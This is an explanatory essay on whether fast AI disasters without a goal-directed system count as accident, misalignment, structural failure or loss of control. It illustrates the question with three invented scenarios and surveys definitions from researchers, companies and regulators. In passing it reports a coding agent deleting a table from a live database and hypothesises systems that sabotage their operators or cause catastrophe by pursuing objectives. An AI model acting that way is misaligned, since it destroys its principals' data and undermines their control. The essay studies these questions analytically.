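# Whether fast AI disasters without a goal-directed system count as misalignment, accident or loss of control

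## What is a fast AI disaster without a goal-directed system?

A fast AI disaster without a goal-directed system is an event in which automated systems harm a region or a society within minutes or hours, although none of them was working towards that harm. A forecasting model may make a bad prediction that other machines act on immediately. Trading programs may react to one another until prices collapse, or a faulty model may fail everywhere companies have installed it. Researchers, AI companies, international bodies and legislators have written definitions that might cover such events, but the definitions differ, so the same event might count as an accident, as misalignment (roughly, an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) or as a loss of control.

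Much of the writing on AI catastrophe is about goal-directed systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI system that pursues a fixed objective, which its designers specified imperfectly because human preferences are too complex to write down in full. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system tends to bring about catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The danger in their model comes from extraordinary competence. But a power grid can also fail through incompetence, and a crude program connected to power stations may not meet the conditions under which the theorem shows simple behaviour to be safe.

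### Goals, speed and disaster

A system is goal-directed if an outcome it works towards best explains its behaviour, and if it would act differently when reaching that outcome required different actions. A navigation program computes a new route when a bridge closes, so the destination explains what it does. A lamp on a timer is not goal-directed, because it comes on at six whether or not anyone is at home. The test is about behaviour, so a system can meet it without consciousness or desire. Formal accounts of goals make finer distinctions, but this test is enough for simple cases.

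Experts use the word "goal" in different ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. One expert attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another described a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database while working through a checklist it had drawn up, and counted the subtask as an AI goal in conflict with a human goal. The two experts could agree about everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it had a goal of its own.

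An agentless disaster is one in which no AI system was pursuing the harmful outcome. This definition covers two situations. On the goal-free reading, no AI component has a goal, and each one turns inputs into outputs or follows fixed rules. On the limited-goal reading, some components have goals, but these are narrow and do not include the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for the limited-goal reading by stating that "accidental" describes unintended harm and does not imply that every component malfunctioned. A system can perform its task well and still cause an outcome its designers tried to avoid.

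The boundary of the limited-goal reading is unclear, however. An AI system that skilfully pursues a bad objective may also cause harm only as a means or a by-product, without aiming at the harm itself. A useful test is whether one system's goal, competently pursued, would have been enough to produce the harm. If so, the event belongs with the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe. If the harm needed many systems, each with a modest goal, the event is agentless in the limited-goal sense. The coding agent and its database table are a borderline case.

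An event is fast if it is over, or past repair, before people can notice it, understand it and intervene. This depends on how quickly people can respond, so no fixed number of minutes defines it. An hour may be enough for one control room but far too short for a thousand companies that each know only part of what is happening. Understanding a problem also takes longer than noticing it. An operator may hear the alarm in the first minute and need twenty more to find the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the related concern that AI agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, because these systems carry out tasks on their own.

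Only the event has to be fast. The conditions for it may take years to build up. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, compare such conditions to the slope before an avalanche. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Some definitions depend on whether one measures the event or the build-up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a mistake as harm from a short sequence of outputs, and reserves "structural risk" for causes that extend over so long a time that people could in principle have counteracted them. A seven-minute crash whose conditions built up over ten years could fit both definitions.

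*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" to a degree that may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It may result directly or indirectly from the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems, and the definition expressly includes incidents that come from interactions between systems. Because the definition depends only on the harm and its connection to AI, an event can be called a disaster without settling what a system was pursuing or who was at fault.

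### Three test cases

In the grid case, the company that runs a region's electricity grid uses a software firm's model to forecast wind power for the next hour. The firm specified only that the model should have a small average error on past weather. A second supplier wrote the dispatch program, which reads the forecast and switches gas-fired power stations on or off in a fixed order. Three engineers in a control room supervise both and can take over by hand. One winter evening, a weather front unlike any in the training data leads the model to forecast strong wind. The dispatch program shuts down four stations, each of which needs half an hour to restart. Six minutes later the wind drops, the grid's frequency falls and alarms sound. The engineers look for a broken power station, the usual cause of such alarms. They could still save most of the region by cutting off part of it, but they would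 have to understand the problem first. Within five minutes of the alarms, protective equipment has disconnected the lines and the whole region has lost power. The outage lasts through three days of frost, and people die.

Shah and colleagues use a similar example, in which an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. In the grid case, a forecaster and a rule-following dispatch program do that agent's work, and neither is goal-directed. The dispatch program switches off the same stations in the same order even when doing so no longer balances the grid, as happens in this case.

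In the market case, forty investment firms run trading programs, some written in-house and some bought from vendors. Each program has a limited goal, such as keeping its firm's losses under a ceiling, and will try another exchange if the first one closes. Each firm has a risk desk that can switch its program off, the exchanges can halt trading, and a regulator oversees the exchanges. One afternoon a pension fund makes a large but ordinary sale. Prices dip, and several programs sell to stay under their ceilings. Their sales lower prices further, and other programs sell for the same reason. The programs that would normally buy at this point withdraw, as their owners specified for violent markets. After three minutes the largest exchange halts trading automatically, and the programs send their orders to smaller exchanges that have no such halt. Seven minutes after the pension fund's sale, share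 prices have fallen by a third, and automatic demands for collateral have driven two large banks into default. Wages and pensions go unpaid for weeks. Every program worked as specified, and during those seven minutes each risk desk could see little beyond its own firm's orders.

In the shared-model case, a developer has trained a model to classify login requests as genuine or fraudulent, and thousands of organisations have built it into their services, including hospitals, pharmacies, banks and emergency call centres. The developer specified that the model should catch fraud and turn away few genuine users. Its staff supervise the model through averages that are updated once an hour, while each organisation monitors only its own service. The developer then releases an update that classes nearly every request as fraudulent. The update passed its tests because a labelling error had corrupted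 both the training data and the test data. The services install it automatically and lock the accounts of everyone the model rejects. Local technicians suspect their own networks. Within an hour every copy has failed in the same way, and the developer withdraws the update a few minutes later. By then staff have millions of accounts to unlock by hand, and many clinics cannot open their patients' records for a week. The classifier has no goal in the sense defined above, and it would keep sorting requests in the same way whatever happened to the hospitals.

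All three cases are invented, so they are not evidence of how likely such events are. Inventing them has an advantage, though, because nobody can dispute the facts and the only disagreement left is over what to call them.

No event of this kind on record has reached catastrophic scale. One threshold for catastrophe, set by the AI company Anthropic in 2023 and quoted in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), is "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" caused directly by an AI model. The closest event in financial terms is the "flash crash" of 2010, which took over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes before people reversed the damage, according to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. Anthropic's threshold is a weak test for the market case because, as *Measurement challenges*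 points out, a definition that looks for harm caused by one model does not adequately capture threats from several interacting models.

Shah and colleagues think it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could do severe harm, meaning harm to humanity as a whole. They argue that defences against attackers should also stop honest errors, and that where no such defences are needed, ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that accidentally discovers a destructive technology. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) think that malfunctions unrelated to misalignment might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because nobody can easily guarantee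 their absence in advance. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns how bad a single error is likely to be and the other whether errors will stop. A regional blackout can also be a disaster under the OECD's definition while falling far short of what Shah and colleagues mean by severe harm.

### How agreed facts leave the name open

Even if everyone agreed on what happened in each of the eleven minutes of the grid case, several different descriptions of it could all be true. Calling it a forecasting failure identifies a cause. Calling it unintended describes a state of mind, or the lack of one. Saying that the engineers lost control describes a loss of human power over events, and calling it negligent blames somebody.

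People get confused when they use one word for several of these purposes, and "accident" is the clearest example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", which covers intent and cause but not blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, nevertheless objected that talking about accident risk absolves the people who research, develop and deploy the technology, when they should have known better. In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, went further, saying that when a company's product fails, as with the Boeing 737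 MAX, the word seemed to him closer to an accusation. They disagreed about the word, not about the facts of any of these events. Krueger took it to excuse people, while Byrnes took it to mean only that nobody had intended the result.

Some differences in terminology are harmless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accidents" for harm that occurs when humans or AI systems do not realise the consequences of their decisions, and Shah and colleagues call much the same thing a "mistake" when an AI system is the source. But the term "loss of control" can have legal effects. Stix and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI models should identify, respond to and report. Whether an event is classified as loss of control can therefore determine whether a developer has to report it under that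 heading.

Existing classifications apply different criteria to the same event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks into accident, misuse and structure, according to whether a system behaved in unintended ways, a person used it unethically, or the surrounding incentives and interactions produced the harm. Researchers who use the concept of intent alignment ask whether an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and they separate misalignment from mistakes by whether the system "knew" that its outputs would cause harm the developer did not intend. *TASRA* classifies risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

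The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction, separate from the systemic risks that come from widespread deployment of AI. It uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. European Union law instead uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one such risk.

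## Are they accidents, misuse or structural failures?

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their essay in 2019, people usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Under this division, a fake video made to cause political disruption is misuse, while a crash in which a self-driving car misreads its surroundings is an accident, because the harm comes from a system "behaving in unintended ways". Many people still divide the risks this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accident and misuse as the usual categories of intent. It recommends checks on customers and stronger security to address deliberate harm, and better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures to address unintentional harm.

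None of the three test cases is misuse, because nobody in them meant any harm. In the market case, every trading program did what its owner had specified. If an accident requires a system that misbehaves, the market case is not an accident either, and a classification needs a third category to include it.

### Structure as a third kind of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the ideas of misuse and accident direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, where a person or a system went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for the guilty. The chain is often much longer, and people could intervene at many earlier points. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because its schedules interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and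 on one prominent interpretation this helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to a catastrophe without breaking down.

They use "structure" to mean the environment people act in and the incentives they face, and they think AI and structure can each change the other. AI might improve sensors and data processing enough for one state to find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The threatened state might then feel forced to strike first in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow in which no AI system took part. In the other direction, competition and career pressure can push competent people to build or release less safe AI systems.

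Some evidence supports this effect of competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse or hard to trace. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race frequently chose unsafe development, which was faster and paid better than safe development, even in the treatment with the highest private risk. The experiment shows that a risk to oneself may not outweigh the attraction of getting ahead, although a game among recruited participants cannot show how a bank or an electricity supplier would behave.

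In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, someone who thinks in terms of misuse looks for a malicious individual whose motives or access could be changed, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents looks for an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, harm would have been much less likely if that one agent had behaved differently. The third perspective, a structural explanation, applies when the risk would stay roughly the same even if one agent behaved differently.

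A counterfactual test is to imagine each agent in turn behaving better while all the others stay as they are, and to estimate how far the risk falls. The test concerns the risk, not the particular event. Without the skier who set it off, an avalanche would not have happened at that minute, but on a steep enough slope the next skier would have started one.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly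 considering cutting the self-driving unit. The apparent technical accident therefore had causes in the company's internal politics and its market.

The official findings complicate this account, because they show that the commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published them nine months after the essay in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. According to the full NTSB report, it classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the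 design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber's self-driving car was designed not to brake hard in an imminent collision just to reduce the force of the impact. It relied instead on the human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian* reported that Uber's stated reason was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", which is a more respectable motive than vanity but does not rule vanity out.

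The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, which the agency traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. The agency's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" (Engadget, *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, 2019).

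An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent this death. But anyone monitoring a mostly reliable machine alone may stop paying attention, so replacing this operator with another might have left the test fleet nearly as dangerous. Changing the company's safety practices would have helped a great deal. Whether that makes the crash structural depends on whether a whole company can count as one agent. If Uber is a single agent, a change in its behaviour would have cut the risk, and the crash was an accident caused largely by its carelessness. If the agents are Uber's engineers and operators, the company is the structure they worked in.

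### The three cases

In the grid case, the software firm could have tested its forecasting model on rare weather fronts or made it flag unreliable forecasts. The control room could then have kept more power stations running. The supplier of the dispatch program could have reduced the risk about as much by making it always keep some stations in reserve. The company that runs the grid could have required either precaution. Each of the three could have cut the risk substantially on its own, so the blackout is an accident by the counterfactual test.

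The grid case also resembles the self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings. Nobody intended the forecast of strong wind to be wrong, but the model may well have met its only specification, a small average error on past weather. So "unintended" has to mean contrary to what people wanted, not just to what they specified, or even this case would be hard to call an accident.

The firm may have specified so little for structural reasons. Suppose that grid companies everywhere award contracts to the forecaster with the lowest average error. A firm that spends its budget on predicting rare storms then loses the contract to one that does not, so its caution changes almost nothing, and the region gets the same kind of model from a different supplier. In that case the blackout is still an accident, but it also has a structural cause, as the Uber crash did.

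The market crash, by contrast, was structural, because no trader or exchange could have reduced the risk much alone. If any one firm had removed its program, the other thirty-nine would still have been trading. A firm that told its program to hold its shares while prices fell would have risked exceeding its own loss limit while the others went on selling. If the pension fund had postponed its sale, another large sale could have set off the same reaction later. The largest exchange already had an automatic halt, but the orders moved to smaller exchanges, and if one of those had also introduced a halt, they would have moved to the next.

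The regulator, however, could have ordered every exchange to halt at the same moment. If the regulator counts as one more agent, a change in one agent's behaviour would have reduced the risk, and the market case looks like an accident. One could reply that the regulator makes the rules under which the others act, so changing its behaviour changes the structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves mention legislatures, agencies and courts as the institutions through which countries alter structural pressures. The reply is reasonable, but it means that one has to decide who acts within a structure and who shapes it before applying the test, and a very large exchange may do both.

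The shared-model case is partly an accident and partly a structural failure. The developer could have prevented most of the harm by checking its labels independently or by sending the update to a hundred services before the rest. This makes the case an accident, and a more straightforward one than the blackout, because the classifier clearly went wrong. A hospital that kept a manual way of unlocking its records would have protected its own patients, but thousands of other organisations would still have been locked out. No single customer could change how many services depended on one model and installed its updates automatically. The developer's error caused the failure, and the concentration of customers made it so large. The error matters most if we count only the chance of harm, but the structure matters at least as much if we also count severity.

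### When two states' defences set each other off

Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a military counterpart to the market case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Two hostile states in a severe crisis have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons so close together that their software has to react to signs of attack within a split second. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks, and the other side's software detects this real attack and responds. The two states could be at war before anyone in either government understands what happened, although neither government wanted a war and neither system had one as its goal. The states could not have found the problem by testing, because rivals do not test their weapons' software against each other's in advance.

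Altmann and Sauer point out that commercial algorithms already drive each other into runaway escalation. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to 23.7 million dollars before one seller intervened. In the flash crash of 2010, automatic circuit breakers suspended trading, but no authority can halt both sides in a conflict between states. During the Cold War, people could still interrupt an escalation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls how in 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Petrov had time to doubt the warning because missiles took ten to thirty minutes to arrive. The swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario would allow no such delay.

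If one state required a person to approve every response, the exchange would stop after the first false shot, or at least slow to a speed at which people could telephone each other. Because a change by one agent would reduce the risk considerably, the counterfactual test points to an accident. Yet the state has a strong reason not to make that change, because if the attack is real it may lose its weapons while somebody deliberates. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Incentives drive both this case and the trading case, so both are structural in the ordinary sense. The counterfactual test identifies only the trading case as structural, because one firm's restraint is useless when thirty-nine others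 go on selling.

There are good reasons to doubt that states will automate in this way. Horowitz argues that armed forces want their systems to work, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options on nuclear weapons. Faster detection might also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz questions the fear that AI will expose hidden nuclear forces, since mobile launchers would move before a strike arrived and monitoring submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. Horowitz thinks the states most tempted by dangerous automation are those that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike.

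The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reported that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that military AI outside the nuclear forces could still push leaders towards faster reactions and more errors. Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to assess either side's case empirically. The escalation scenario therefore rests on reasoning and on analogies with markets and Cold War false alarms.

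### A category or a perspective

If a blackout can be both an accident and structural, "structural" may not name a separate category. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes structure as first and foremost a perspective. Taking this perspective means examining how incentives lead people, even competent and well-intentioned ones, to act in ways that cause harm. One can examine any risk this way, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Clarke adds that the avalanche comparison expresses essentially the same idea as Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly a process that reaches the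 same outcome whichever agents carry it out.

This reading suits the shared-model case, because the developer's error and the concentration of customers can both count as causes. It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's request for a structural perspective to complement the other two. But it conflicts with how others use the term. Krueger recommended Clarke's post as a good primer and in the same list estimated that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". That estimate only makes sense if some risks can be classed as structural and others can't. Clarke allows for such a category in a footnote, made up of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague.

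Some cases clearly fall inside those boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that certain risks can arise without any malice or incompetence, and the market case is one of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides risks into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks, and such cases fit the third category. It uses "systemic" for effects that emerge when AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems, even if no single AI system behaves badly. The *International AI Safety Report* and EU law do not use the word in this sense. The grid case is harder to place in that division because a wind forecast has no goals, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes misalignment as the pursuit of wrong goals.

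Clarke later became less enthusiastic about these terms. Replying to a critical comment on the post, Clarke wrote that "when stuff goes wrong, it can be due to malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", and often to a mixture of all three. One could call an event an accident if it was mostly due to incompetence and structural if mostly due to incentives, but Clarke thought the meaning of "mostly" was unclear and saw little need for the labels.

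The three plain questions work well for the grid case, where we can ask how competent the forecasting firm was and what its customers rewarded. They work less well for the market case. Forty charities with no interest in profit might still want to protect their savings and set up programs that react to one another in the same way. Part of the harm comes from the interaction between the programs, so better motives would not remove it.

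### Can a known risk lead to an accident?

In a critical comment, Krueger objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident. Krueger thought the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would probably make the car less safe, so they had chosen to put looking good first. In the discussion under the 2023 post on the accident and misuse dichotomy, Krueger wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Krueger didn't want to call such decisions misuse either, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In Krueger's view, people are somewhat selfish and accept a small increase in everyone's risk in return for a large benefit to themselves.

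A comment on the Forum post lists finer legal distinctions. A person may intend a harm, or may foresee it as a side effect without aiming at it (oblique intent). A reckless person knows harm is possible, and a negligent person should have known. In this list, a harm is an accident only if nobody could have expected the person to know. Krueger uses the word in close to this narrow sense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition mentions only unintended behaviour, so it also covers negligence and recklessness. The Uber engineers took a known risk, whichever usage is adopted.

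The test cases don't specify what anyone knew. The forecasting firm was reckless if it saw its model fail on unusual weather fronts and sold it anyway, but at most negligent if it never checked. The market case is harder because each firm knows that its own selling lowers prices a little, and perhaps that other firms have similar programs, but the collapse depends on total selling, which no firm controls. How a court would judge these cases is a separate question.

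In the reply about the Boeing 737 MAX, Shah also wrote that, compared with "accident", "structural" sounds much more like a claim that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". If so, Krueger's preferred term blames developers less than "accident", the term Krueger wanted to drop. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still thought "structural risk" was often the better description of reality. Krueger worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers merely need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

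Each of them is right about a different test case. In the grid case, somebody could have been more careful, and a purely structural account would hide that. In the market case, more care at one firm would have achieved very little, and investigators would waste their time looking for the careless firm.

Byrnes, who defended the word "accident", agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined a war in which generals on both sides use artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems did what the generals wanted, so this was not an accident in his sense, and he did not think either side had necessarily misused them. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome, and suggested thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications". This also applies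 to the trading programs, since each firm told its program to limit losses but gave no instructions for an afternoon when everyone else was doing the same.

### Kilian's classification of structural risks

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, accepts that structural risk is clearer as a perspective but still classifies the risks. An "antecedent structural cause" is a social condition that precedes the more direct hazard, as when economic competition leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly. An "antecedent AI system cause" is a technology that makes harm more likely by changing society, and Kilian's main example is the effect of social media algorithms on political opinion. In "deleterious feedback loops", social conditions and technology keep making each other worse. Kilian says the driving forces are trust, power and incentives, and traces them at every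 level from the individual to the world.

The forecasting contracts that reward a low average error are an antecedent structural cause of the blackout. Dependence on a single login model is also an antecedent cause, but it is hard to say which kind because customers' purchasing habits and the model's success produced it together. Kilian admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

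The market crash is a feedback loop, but most of the loops Kilian describes are political and commercial races that run for years. Kilian contrasts structural risks with "a finite accident or attack", and Google DeepMind's definition also reserves the term "structural risk" for causes that extend over a long time. Kilian's paper cites the flash crash of 2010 as a reminder of how "isolated system failures can spread quickly", but in the market case no isolated system failed. Kilian's framework is better at explaining how the conditions for a fast disaster develop than at classifying the disaster itself.

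The structural category is also very broad. Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so identifying a structural cause does little to distinguish one disaster from another. At least for AI agents, there was also little structural harm to classify by early 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for such agents, described their structural risks as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised.

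Kilian's more practical suggestions are an index and agent-based modelling. The index would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces integrate it, how policy responds and how dependent people become on it. In agent-based modelling, a researcher gives simulated companies, governments and individuals rules of behaviour and runs their interactions hundreds or thousands of times. A researcher could use such a model to turn the counterfactual test into an experiment, by making one of the forty trading firms more cautious, simulating the afternoon a thousand times and counting the crashes. The count would still depend on the rules the researcher wrote for the other thirty-nine firms.

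## Do definitions based on intent or knowledge leave them out?

Accident, misuse and structure are ways of explaining how harm came about. Many alignment researchers instead start with the AI system alone and what it is trying to do. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers call this property intent alignment, and Christiano deliberately defined it narrowly.

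Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant. Suppose the assistant believes that H likes apples and buys some, although H prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what H wanted and was wrong only about what that was. He means the definition *de dicto*, so the assistant has to aim at "what H wants" but need not aim at oranges in particular. An aligned system can therefore misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect, and it might even build an unaligned system while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the system more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

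This definition splits the job of building AI that does what people want into two parts, which Rohin Shah called motivation and competence in a comment on it. Shah thought that a well-motivated system would still make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction. In the same discussion, Wei Dai found the split useful but doubted that all the urgent problems were problems of motivation. A forecasting error that cuts off a region's heating in winter is a problem of competence that is urgent for the people who live there.

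### A system that tries to do nothing

The assistant with the apples is trying to do something, but a wind forecaster isn't, in any ordinary sense. In 2021 Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, that a system is misaligned "if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, this makes a pocket calculator misaligned even when it adds correctly, because it isn't trying to do anything and so isn't trying to do what we want.

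The sentence could also mean that a misaligned system is trying to do something we don't want. On this narrower reading, a calculator is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it isn't trying to do anything.

Christiano's other remarks support the restricted reading. When Filan asked whether talk of intent assumes that AI systems have beliefs and desires as people do, Christiano called it a shorthand that probably would not apply very cleanly to real systems. He distinguished a system that tries to do the right thing from one that merely isn't trying to do something bad, and said he would be happy with a system that had no intentions. A wind forecaster cannot recognise H or communicate with H, and in 2018 Christiano allowed that it may be meaningless to ask whether such a system is aligned with H.

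The choice of reading changes the verdict on two of the three test cases. On the literal reading, the forecasting model and dispatch program in the grid case and the login classifier in the shared-model case were all misaligned. But they had been just as misaligned on every uneventful day before, so calling them misaligned doesn't explain what went wrong. On the restricted reading, the concept of alignment doesn't apply to them. The forty trading programs in the market case do have goals, if limited ones. Each was trying to keep its firm's losses under a ceiling, as its firm wanted, so each was aligned on either reading, even though together they drove two large banks into default.

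Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer what a system is trying to do from what it was optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but a given human isn't necessarily trying to maximise it. Likewise, the fact that developers trained the forecaster to reduce its average error doesn't show that it has a motive to do so.

His reason for caring about intention concerns very large catastrophes. If a robot army killed everyone, he told Filan, it would not have done so at random, because such a specific sequence of actions needs some force to keep it on track. That argument is persuasive about extinction but much less so about a blackout, where the people who built the grid had already arranged the sequence. The forecaster only had to supply one wrong prediction, and the dispatch program and the protective equipment then acted as their designers had specified. A harmful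 process can therefore stay on track because of how people have connected the machines, even if nothing intends the harm.

Christiano treats alignment as only part of AI risk. He attributed perhaps half of the risk in the early shift from human to machine thinking to systems working at cross purposes with people. He attributed the other half to difficulties that are harder to class as technical or social, and also mentioned wars in which AI "just plays a part in the story". So saying that a disaster involved no failure of intent alignment doesn't imply that it was unimportant.

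### Judging a system by its results

People who lose their heating in an AI disaster may not care what any program was trying to do. Some researchers use the term "outcome alignment" to mean that a system's effects match what people want, whatever the system intends, so a system with no intentions can still be misaligned in this sense.

But "what people want" can mean either the task an operator set for a system or everything the operator cares about. An employer may want her elderly parents to be well looked after without wanting her accountant to do it. The wind forecaster and the login classifier fail by both standards. The trading programs are harder to judge. A program that sold early enough did its task, which was to keep its firm's losses under the ceiling. But its owners presumably also wanted the banks to be open the next morning, and every program made that slightly less likely.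 It is also unclear whose wishes should count, since the people whose wages did not arrive had never operated any of the programs.

Outcome definitions stay close to what people ultimately care about, and they cover all three cases. But they also count any unreliable machine as misaligned, even a broken thermostat. Under them, any work that makes AI more capable starts to look like alignment research, because a more accurate forecaster has better effects. Unlike Christiano's definition, outcome definitions also miss a system that tries to sabotage its operator but fails, because it does no harm until it succeeds.

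The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a definition that lies between the two. It defined an aligned system as one that is "smarter-than-human" and "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano thought this was basically his own definition. Wei Dai thought that "reliably" demanded more, and that most people would say an assistant who correctly brought home oranges was pursuing beneficial goals more reliably than one who brought apples. If Dai is right, alignment in MIRI's sense includes competence, and an error can count against a system's alignment.

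MIRI's formula still does not cover the three cases. It applies to systems smarter than humans, which a login classifier is not, and the forecaster, the dispatch program and the classifier pursue no goals. The formula also gives only the conditions for being aligned, so it leaves open whether a system that doesn't meet them is misaligned or outside the subject, as Christiano's wording did with the calculator. In a broader usage, which Wei Dai also traced to MIRI, "AI alignment" is the research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced AI so that running it has good results. That topic would include many failures unrelated to motives, but a crude wind forecaster is hardly "sufficiently advanced".

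### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Where Christiano's definition depends on what a system is trying to do, the Google DeepMind paper of April 2025 turns on what the system knows. Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
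- **Mistakes:** the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent it.

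The scheme groups dangers that call for similar countermeasures. Developers need different defences against misuse, where the adversary is a human, and misalignment, where it is an AI. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen mainly because the real world is complex. Structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture.

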